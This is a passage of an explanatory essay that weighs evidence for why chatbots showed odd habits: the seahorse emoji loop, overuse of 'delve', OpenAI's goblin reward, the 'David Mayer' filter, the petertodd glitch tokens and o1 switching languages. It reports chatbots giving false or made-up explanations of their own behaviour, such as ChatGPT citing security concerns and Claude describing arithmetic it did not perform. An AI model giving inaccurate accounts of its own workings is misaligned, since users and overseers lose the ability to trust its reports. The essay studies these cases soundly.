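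To study the second fault, Vogel used a technique called the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* in 2020. A model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which revises a vector at every position, and it normally scores the possible next tokens only from the last layer's vector. As the tutorial *The logit lens* points out, nothing in the calculation requires the vector to come from the last layer. A researcher can take the vector h from any layer L and calculate

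score of token i at layer L = e_i · h_L

where e_i is the token's output embedding. The tokens with the highest scores show roughly what the model would write if it had to stop at that layer.

Sandoval, for example, applied this to the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11. In the working prompt, "9", the start of the right answer, became the most likely token at layer 25, with a probability of 22% (a chart in the same paper gives 58.5%). In the failing prompt, "9" had a probability of 0.3% at that layer, and the most likely token was "both".

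Vogel found that the model forms a combination of "seahorse" and "emoji" in its intermediate layers. For an emoji that exists, such a combination would match the output embedding of the right token, or of the first of several tokens. No token matches a seahorse emoji, so the final step gives the highest scores to the nearest alternatives. An invented example with three numbers per vector, standing for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", shows how this could work. Suppose the model has arrived at (1, 1, 1):

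| Token | Output embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Laptop emoji | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Seahorse emoji, if there were one | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |

Without the last row, three tokens tie for first place, and the model picks one at random. Once it has written a fish emoji, that emoji is part of its input, so it can recognize the mistake on the next step. But it still has the same target and the same vocabulary, so the next attempt fails too.

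Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* describes a rival explanation from a user named van der Meulen. In that account, the model splits "seahorse" into "sea" and "horse", shifts toward sea life and picks the tropical fish emoji. It then corrects itself because statements followed by corrections are common in its training text. The claim about corrections could be true alongside Vogel's explanation, and it helps explain why the model keeps going. Unlike Vogel's explanation, the claim about splitting implies that "jellyfish" should also cause trouble when a tokenizer splits it, even though a jellyfish emoji exists.

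### How strong is the evidence?

The logit lens requires access to a model's weights, so Vogel had to use an open model rather than GPT-5 or Claude. The result applies to ChatGPT only if ChatGPT fails for the same reason. That seems likely, because the explanation depends on the emoji standard having no seahorse, which is true for every model.

The lens also shows only part of what a model is computing, as *interpreting GPT* warns. Describing a model's internal state as "seahorse plus emoji" assumes that the vectors passed between layers behave linearly. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that researchers rely too heavily on this assumption, though treating changes to the vectors as simple additions does seem to work in some cases.

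A more basic limitation is that the user's request already contains the words "seahorse" and "emoji", so anyone would expect to find both ideas in the middle layers, whatever causes the failure. Finding them there makes it less likely that the model misunderstood the request, but it doesn't prove that the missing token causes the model's repeated failed attempts to produce the emoji.

A tester could check Vogel's explanation directly by preventing a model from writing the token for an emoji that exists, such as the penguin. If the explanation is right, the model should start producing other birds and correcting itself. This is easy to do on an open model, and it might work on a closed one, since some APIs let developers ban particular tokens. The reverse test is to add a seahorse token to an open model, with an output embedding that fits the combination Vogel found, and see whether the model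 writes it once and stops.

The well-known examples are from 2025, and companies have since replaced the models involved. A newer chatbot may answer correctly because its training text included articles about the seahorse emoji, but still fail the same way on an emoji nobody has written about. A fair retest would therefore ask for several other emoji that people wrongly remember as existing.

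## Why did ChatGPT overuse "delve", mention goblins and refuse to say "David Mayer"?

A missing token can't explain why a chatbot uses an ordinary word too often. In 2024, the American investor Paul Graham posted that he had received an email containing the word "delve", which he took as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. The post got over 17 million views, according to *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026).

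The word really had become more common. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts of biomedical papers and found that "delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words between 2020 and 2024. Since "omicron" had also become much more common in those years, a rise alone doesn't implicate ChatGPT. They therefore had GPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new ones from the summaries. They found 21 words that had become more common for no obvious reason and that GPT-3.5 used more than the human authors did. These are the uses per million words for three of them:

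| Text | "delves" | "intricate" | "underscores" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts | 0.3 | 6 | 5 |
| Preprint abstracts | 3 | 18 | 5 |
| Mostly news | 0.8 | 5 | 2 |
| Wikipedia | 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Abstracts by GPT-3.5 | 183 | 163 | 60 |
| Abstracts by GPT-4o mini | 23 | 316 | 1,049 |

In April 2024, Alex Hern of The Guardian suggested that ChatGPT picked up its overuse of "delve" from the workers who helped train it. AI companies often hire people in Africa and other poorer regions to write example answers and rate a model's answers. Hern wrote that Nigerians use "delve" much more in business English than people in England or the US do.

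This explanation claims that training on human feedback made "delve" more frequent and that the workers who gave the feedback favored the word because of their regional English. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, for example if tired workers anywhere prefer answers that sound scholarly.

### Did human feedback promote the words?

In the table, "delves" is far less common in all four human collections than in GPT-3.5's output. This is evidence against the simplest alternative, that ChatGPT used the word as often as the text it learned from, though OpenAI hasn't published that text.

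Juzek and Ward then compared the base version of Llama 2, which was trained only to predict text, with the chat version, which was also trained on example conversations and human ratings. They measured how well each version predicted the human abstracts and GPT-3.5's, with lower scores meaning better predictions. The base version predicted both about equally well (1.62 and 1.63), but the chat version predicted GPT-3.5's better (0.89, against 1.05 for the human ones). The two versions have the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from the further training. It might have little to do with "delve", though, because GPT-3.5's abstracts differ from human ones in many other ways.

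In a later study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and had them write the rest. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words and the base version 0.6 times. The reported increase of over 8,000% is very imprecise because the base version used the word only once or twice in about 2.3 million words. But the increase itself is real, since the tuned version used the word more than a hundred times. Of 32 words that earlier research had identified as typical of AI writing, 28 were more common in the tuned version.

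This is good evidence that something in the tuning promoted such words. It's weaker evidence that human ratings did, because the tuned version was also trained to follow instructions, use tools and avoid harmful answers. Juzek and Ward note that nobody has linked those steps to overused words, but that may be only because nobody has looked for a link.

If ratings caused the overuse, people should prefer texts containing the overused words. In their 2024 study, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without these words. The participants showed no significant preference overall (p = 0.174). When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they chose the other abstract about 58% of the time, perhaps because they associated the word with ChatGPT. The researchers had also forced GPT-3.5 to use the words, which may have made those abstracts worse.

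For the 2025 study, the researchers recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Llama wrote many abstracts from the same notes, and participants chose between one that happened to contain many of the promoted words and one of similar length with few. The researchers excluded 187 people, most of them for failing attention checks. The remaining participants made 4,039 choices, and 52.4% favored the version with more of the words.

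Juzek and Ward report a p-value below 0.01 for this result, but their test treats all the choices as independent, even though they concerned only 30 pairs of abstracts. They also ran a regression that accounts for this grouping, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts 52.4% only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, for a p-value of about 0.13. (The regression's published p-value, below 0.001, apparently tests whether the share differs from zero instead of from 50%.) The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that raters like these words.

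A preference that small could still matter, because training can amplify a slight but consistent bias in the ratings. But the experiment provides little evidence about "delve" in particular, because the researchers had removed every abstract containing it or any of the other 20 words from their first study. They did this because of the backlash against those words.

### Was the reason African English?

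The evidence for this claim is much weaker. Juzek and Ward looked for their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, a set of text collections from different countries, and did not find them especially common in any variety of English. But most of the collections contain only about a million words. At its rate in the news texts, "delve" would appear about twice in each. A country that used it twice as often would have about four uses, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

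Ugwuanyi searched a much larger collection of online news and found that "delve into" was most common in Asian varieties of English, such as those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top, which counts against treating "delve" as a distinctively African word. But Hern compared Nigeria with England and the US, and Nigerians could still use the word more than people in either country. Ugwuanyi's results also come from news and may not hold for business English.

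Some people who objected to Graham's post gave Hern's claim a little support. One wrote that Nigerians had learned most of these supposed AI words in school and used them in formal writing before AI existed. Ugwuanyi quotes others who feared that professors would accuse African students of cheating for using English they had learned in class.

GPT-4o mini used "delves" about an eighth as often as GPT-3.5, but "underscores" 17 times as often. If the workers' regional vocabulary were the main cause, it's not clear why use of one word fell while use of the other rose. OpenAI may have acted against "delve" after the complaints, or its raters may have grown tired of it.

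Juzek and Ward leave open why raters would favor the words. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Raters who have to skim unfamiliar text may also take an impressive word as a sign of quality. The 2025 experiment couldn't separate these explanations from regional English, because all its participants came from the regions where companies recruit raters. A useful test would give the same pairs to Nigerians, Indians, Britons and Americans of similar ages, with the same time limit.

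### How a reward spread the goblins

OpenAI later reported tracing an overused word to its model's training. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. While the company was checking the model's verbal habits, a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

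Users noticed more of these creatures in GPT-5.4. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that in April 2026 users also found that the system prompt for OpenAI's Codex told GPT-5.5 never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Ethan Mollick reasoned that companies usually keep such prompts as short as possible, so the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without that instruction. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* dates his post to April 28, the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

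Mollick's inference was sound, and other users could test it. Codex stores the prompt in a file on the user's computer, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the line about goblins. Anyone could give GPT-5.5 the same tasks with and without that line and count how often it mentioned creatures. Users could measure the habit this way, but not find out where it came from.

OpenAI found its first clue in "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Part of this difference could come from who chose the setting, since people who want a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games.

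The training records provided better evidence. During reinforcement learning, each of a model's answers gets a score, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that scores well. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The score meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favored the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the answers were to the same task, differences between the users who chose Nerdy and those who didn't can't explain this result. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the advantage, so outsiders can't judge how strong the result is. The answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, in which case the score was rewarding playfulness rather than the mention of goblins.

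The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of goblins became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. OpenAI attributes this to reusing some of the model's answers as training examples, which spread the habit further. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so the prompt alone can't have been the cause.

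OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added the line to Codex as a stopgap. The company hasn't reported training the same model with and without the reward, which would be the most direct test. Its account is still much more complete than anything outsiders have for "delve". It also makes the feedback explanation of "delve" more plausible, because it shows that a reward meant for something else can spread a single word. It isn't evidence about whether the raters' regional English was responsible.

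### Who was David Mayer?

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT wouldn't say "David Mayer". It replied, "I'm unable to produce a response," and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found five threads about it on Reddit's conspiracy forum, where many people thought the name referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family that features in many antisemitic conspiracy theories. Another candidate was a theater professor in Manchester. According to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, he suffered in his last years because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used his name as an alias. Others thought the block was aimed at the rebel, or that a David Mayer had used European privacy law to have his data removed.

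"David Mayer" was unlikely to be a glitch token, though some people wondered whether it was one. "David" and "Mayer" are both common names, and glitch tokens had made ChatGPT say strange things rather than end the chat with an error message.

Users learned more by testing what triggered the error than by guessing who Mayer was. ZME Science reported that ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild" but crashed when it started to write "David Mayer". This suggested that OpenAI wasn't trying to hide the heir, David Mayer de Rothschild, who told The Guardian that he hadn't asked for his name to be removed.

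The error also appeared when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. A filter that searched only the user's message for the name would have missed this, so something was probably checking what the model wrote. The name of Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, caused the same error. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), which he directs, quotes him describing how ChatGPT also broke down when his name was the answer to a question.

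Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that the names had no effect in OpenAI's API or developer playground, which suggests the cause was software around the model in the app. An instruction in ChatGPT's system prompt could also explain that result, but a model following an instruction would normally decline in its own words instead of breaking off with an error. By December 3, OpenAI had unblocked "David Mayer" while other names still failed, a change that is easier to make by editing a list than by retraining a model.

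### Why those names?

Users on Reddit and other sites found five more names, and tried to work out what they had in common:

| Name | Best-known person with that name | Possible reason for the block |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | Wrote that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him |
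| Guido Scorza | Member of Italy's data protection authority | Wrote about using privacy law to make ChatGPT delete personal data |
| Jonathan Zittrain | American law professor | None known |
| David Faber | American television reporter | None known |

One theory linked the block to the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites work by both Turley and Zittrain. 404 Media tried the names of other writers cited in the suit, and none caused an error. Ars Technica tried Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, and his name didn't cause an error either. So neither being cited in the lawsuit nor suing OpenAI was enough to get a name blocked.

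Hood's case is the best evidence for a legal motive. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements about him, and that Ars Technica staff ran into the block on his name a few months later. Its reporter, Benj Edwards, concluded that the other names were probably blocked because of similar complaints. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* called this speculation. Edwards replied in the comments that OpenAI knew about his reporting and hadn't disputed it, but OpenAI's silence is weak evidence. He had strong evidence that a filter existed and reasonable evidence for why it included Hood's name, but much less for why it included Zittrain's or Faber's.

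Users found out more on their own about the "David Mayer" refusal than about "delve" or the goblins. A filter acts on each answer, so users could change one name or spelling and see at once whether the error went away. With "delve", outsiders had to use Llama as a substitute for ChatGPT, and with the goblins they could observe the habit but not the training reward behind it.

On December 3, OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", which confirmed that the block came from a separate tool. Two days earlier, Georg Zoeller had come close to this explanation in *The Curious Case of David Mayer, the man ChatGPT cannot name* (2024), which blamed shortcuts in how OpenAI complied with regulations. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, but wouldn't give more detail about its tools or process, according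 to a TechCrunch report quoted in Mind Matters' *Why does OpenAI’s ChatGPT crash at the name “David Mayer”?*.

OpenAI called only the Mayer block a mistake. It didn't explain what had triggered the block or why the other five names were on the list, and it wouldn't say whether the block was connected to the professor in Manchester. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusal to say five things* asked ChatGPT why, and it suggested privacy concerns, biased data, incomplete datasets or a problem with its filters. These suggestions add nothing to users' own guesses, because the model has no record of why a filter outside it stopped an answer.

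## Which stories could not be tested?

Some chatbot behavior was as striking as the "David Mayer" block, but people had no experiment that could settle why it happened.

### The model was withdrawn

In January 2023, while asking GPT-3 to repeat glitch tokens, Matthew Watkins made one request less polite by adding "immediately!" The token was " petertodd", which *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces to the website and usernames of a Bitcoin developer. At a temperature of zero, davinci-instruct-beta answered about equally often with a long run of n's and with "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!" spelled out letter by letter.

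Watkins spent the next few months prompting GPT-3 models with the token and published the results in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (2023). He prompted davinci-instruct-beta 250 times for the Bible character most closely related to " petertodd", and the answer was Satan 75 times and the Devil, Lucifer or the Antichrist another 37 times. For Doctor Who, the answer was the Master, the hero's archenemy, 151 times out of 250. The model's poems about the token were mostly bleak or violent.

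Another GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, usually wrote about something else when asked for a poem about " petertodd". Of 2,000 such poems, 1,042 mentioned " Leilan", a glitch token that comes from a character in the Japanese game Puzzle & Dragons. Only 12 mentioned " petertodd" (0.6%, misstated in the post as 6%).

Some of these associations were clearly real. Watkins compared " petertodd" with an invented name, "petertogg", and with " gmaxwell", the glitch token of another Bitcoin developer, and counted how often text-davinci-003 mentioned artificial intelligence:

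| Question | " petertodd" | "petertogg" | " gmaxwell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do you get when you cross it with language? | About 35% | About 4% | 6% |
| What if it steered human civilization? | Almost 60% | About 4% | About 4% |
| Tell me something reassuring about it | About 15% | 0% | 0% |

These are good controls, and the differences are far too large to be sampling noise. The villain counts are harder to interpret because the post doesn't compare them with counts for another name. Satan and the Master are famous characters, and the model might have named them fairly often for any unfamiliar string.

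Under-training explains why " petertodd" made GPT-3 behave oddly, but it doesn't explain why the results were about villains rather than some other subject. Watkins himself wrote that machine learning theory might account for erratic behavior, but not for this kind.

*′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024) offers an "admittedly vague" hypothesis that GPT-3 had picked up two archetypes, or recurring figures, from human storytelling, a dark trickster and a great mother goddess. Each would correspond to a direction in embedding space, and " petertodd" and " Leilan" would happen to point along those directions. The paper leaves open whether the pattern was real.

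The themes may have more ordinary causes. Watkins noted that people had attacked Todd online over his views on Bitcoin, so GPT-3's training data may have included hostile text about him. The goddess theme of " Leilan" may come from the gods in Puzzle & Dragons and from Tell Leilan, an ancient city in Syria. As with "distribute", the themes could also be partly an accident of the embeddings' starting values, which would have carried over from davinci to davinci-instruct-beta.

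One easy test was to ask GPT-3 the villain questions about " gmaxwell", a username whose owner had faced similar abuse. A better one was to look up which ordinary words lay closest to " petertodd" in GPT-3's embeddings, but OpenAI had never published the embeddings. OpenAI shut down all the GPT-3 models on January 4, 2024.

In the last days, Watkins recorded how text-davinci-003 replaced " petertodd" across 4,608 prompts, which combined 96 ways of asking with 48 kinds of text, from psalms to dad jokes. " Skydragon", also from Puzzle & Dragons, and " Leilan" were by far the most common substitutes, so the pattern didn't depend on one wording. He also generated more than 6,000 pages of interviews with " Leilan". These are much weaker evidence, because the prompt already described Leilan as associated with an archetype and quoted a poem calling her a goddess. The saved outputs are still available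 to count again, but nobody outside OpenAI can ask the models new questions.

The model's behavior had started to change before the shutdown. In early 2023, davinci-instruct-beta insulted the user every time Watkins asked it to repeat "?????-?????-". By December it did so in 3 of 100 runs and repeated the token correctly in the other 97. Watkins concluded that OpenAI had trained the model further. That may be right, but a change in the servers could also have altered which token the model chose when the top scores were close. After the letters "NOTHING IS FAIR", for example, the scores of the two leading tokens differed by only 0.03.

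He also changed his mind about the patch that had seemed to fix ChatGPT's glitch tokens in February 2023. He now thought it more likely that OpenAI had switched to a model with a new vocabulary that lacked most of the old tokens.

A commenter advised Watkins to switch to an open model such as Llama 2, where he could create a glitch token by adding a token without training it. That would show whether untrained tokens tend to produce sinister themes in general, but not what had happened in GPT-3.

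Watkins later tried the original tokens on open models with GPT-3's vocabulary. *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* reports 250 runs of each main prompt on three models. Chatbots summarized the outputs and mostly described " Leilan" as feminine and spiritual. Their accounts of " petertodd" varied from a king to an ordinary man who resists change, with only some hints of a villain. A separate request for lists of associated words produced more negative words.

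This is weak support for the archetypes. The prompts called both tokens archetypes, and one asked what they represented "respectively", which invites a contrast. A pair of ordinary names might have produced a similar contrast. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that its data mostly concerned " Leilan" and described " petertodd" by guessing at the opposite.

### The process was hidden

People could still use OpenAI's o1 when they began to argue about it, but they couldn't see enough of what it was doing to test their explanations. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) explains that the company used reinforcement learning to train the model to write a long chain of thought, or written reasoning, before it answers. In January 2025, users noticed that o1 wrote some of this reasoning in Chinese, Persian or another language even when they had asked in English, according to Fudzilla's *OpenAI thinks in different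 languages* (2025).

Clément Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed to Chinese text in the training data. In a January 9 post quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI new AI model switches languages mid reasoning*, Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies buy expert reasoning data from outside labeling firms, and he suspected the influence of Chinese ones. His theory could explain Chinese but would need further assumptions to explain Persian.

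Others thought that o1 used whichever language suited the problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes* (2025) quotes someone who prefers doing math in Chinese because "each digit is just one syllable". The comparison is loose because a model processes tokens and doesn't pronounce digits. Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT's Algorithm Think in Chinese* quotes Raj Mehta, who suggested that o1 works with abstract concepts and expresses them in whichever language fits best.

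TechSpot reported that Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told TechCrunch that a model doesn't know that languages are different, because "It's all just text to it." A simpler possible explanation, then, is that sampling could produce a Chinese token by chance, and the model would tend to continue in Chinese because its most recent text was Chinese.

These explanations make different predictions, but testing them takes more access than users had:

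| Explanation | Prediction | What a tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese data labelers | A model trained without their examples switches less | The training data and the means to retrain o1 |
| Efficiency | Keeping the reasoning in English makes it longer or less accurate | Control over the reasoning as o1 writes it |
| Chance | Switches begin where two tokens are nearly tied, and don't improve the answer | Token probabilities and a way to restart from the switch |

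Users couldn't read o1's full reasoning because ChatGPT showed only a summary. They could count how often Chinese appeared for different kinds of questions, but more Chinese on math problems would fit both the labeler theory and the efficiency theory. Slashdot reported that Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI told TechCrunch that such observations about a deployed system are "impossible to back up" because the models are so opaque. OpenAI gave Gizmodo no immediate explanation.

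Open reasoning models were easier to examine. Users saw Alibaba's QwQ switch to Chinese during hard problems and then back to English. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar habit in its 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1. An early version, R1-Zero, mixed languages even though DeepSeek had trained it to reason by rewarding correct answers, without giving it human-written reasoning to copy. So a model can develop this habit without examples from labelers.

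DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language and found that performance fell slightly. The efficiency theory predicts this drop, but adding any second goal to training might also reduce accuracy slightly. Neither result shows why o1 switched languages. DeepSeek's models were trained on a lot of Chinese text, and outsiders don't know how much o1 was trained on or what OpenAI rewarded.

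### The witness was unreliable

When people can't look inside a chatbot, they often ask it to explain itself. GPT-4's trouble with the token " davidjl" shows how this can go wrong. Willison recorded in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that the model read the token as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Watkins showed GPT-4 screenshots of such failures, asked for an explanation, and described its replies as rationalization. One of his readers found that GPT-4 often interpreted " davidjl" as "DALL-E", the name of an OpenAI image generator, and wondered whether glitch tokens reveal how a model represents itself, though a misread string is a much simpler explanation.

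In an earlier case, Watkins reported in a comment posted as mwatkins that ChatGPT cited security concerns, among other excuses, when it failed to repeat glitch tokens. The security explanation was almost certainly false, because he could get ChatGPT to produce some of them with other prompts, and there is no sign of a security rule about usernames and fragments of code.

A chatbot has no log of its earlier calculations, and its training text may include users' theories about chatbots. If someone asks why it has become lazy and it answers that it is saving computing power, it may only be repeating what people have written online. A simple control is to ask about a fault the chatbot never had. If it explains that fault just as readily, its explanation of the real one should not count as evidence.

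Researchers can test such stories better with access to a model's internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model got the right answer, but when asked how, it described carrying the one, as schools teach, which the researchers had not found it doing.

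There is also some evidence that models can report on their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) identified the pattern of activity linked to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said it did and named the concept before anything it had written could have revealed it. Lindsey could check the report because he knew which concept he had added, but a user who asks a chatbot about its laziness can't check the answer this way.

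Even with the best settings, a chatbot noticed an artificially inserted concept only about 20% of the time. Noticing such a concept is also much easier than knowing why a habit developed in training. A chatbot that could report its internal states perfectly still wouldn't know whether the company had changed the router that sends it messages.

### The story fitted every result

Some stories could not be tested even with full access, because they fit any result. Suppose a chatbot gives shorter answers when told that it is Friday afternoon. Someone explains that it learned from humans, who wind down before the weekend. If the answers had become longer, the same person could have said that humans hurry to finish their work.

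The strength of a result as evidence depends on how much likelier it is if the theory is true than if it is false:

strength = probability of the result if the theory is true / probability if it is false

Suppose that shorter and longer answers are equally likely if the theory is false. If the theory also gives each outcome a probability of 50%, the likelihood ratio is 1, and neither result is evidence for or against it. If its supporter instead predicts shorter answers with a probability of 90%, the ratio is 1.8 for shorter answers and 0.2 for longer ones. Shorter answers would then support the theory a little, while longer answers would count strongly against it.

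More detail makes the test much stronger. The tester could measure the average length of the answers people post on a programming forum on each weekday, then predict that the chatbot's average lengths will follow the same order. Five days can be ordered in 120 ways, so the chance of a match by luck is 1 in 120. Even if the exact order has only a 50% chance under the theory, a match would be 60 times as likely under the theory as by luck. The winter break theory would have been easier to refute if someone had measured how people write in each month before testing GPT-4.

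To test whether models learn to write less on Fridays from the dates on forum posts, a researcher could train two small models on the same posts, one with the real dates and one with the dates shuffled. If both wrote less on Fridays, they couldn't have learned the habit from the dates.

Watkins's archetype hypothesis is similarly flexible. In davinci's outputs " petertodd" was an antihero, and in text-davinci-003's it was a hero, which Watkins attributed to the later model's extra training. When text-davinci-003 replaced " petertodd" with " Leilan", its supposed opposite, he suggested that the model treated them as two aspects of the same thing. Either explanation could be right, but if both are allowed, almost any output fits the hypothesis.

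A refutable version of the hypothesis would specify the villain direction in advance. Watkins had already tried something similar on GPT-J, moving the embedding of " broccoli" away from a direction linked to the letter B until the model output a different first letter for the word. He could instead have moved " broccoli" along the villain direction and, for comparison, equally far in random directions, then asked someone who didn't know which stories were which to rate how dark they were. If the villain direction produced no darker stories than the random ones, the hypothesis would have failed. This test couldn't be run on GPT-3 because OpenAI never released the embeddings.
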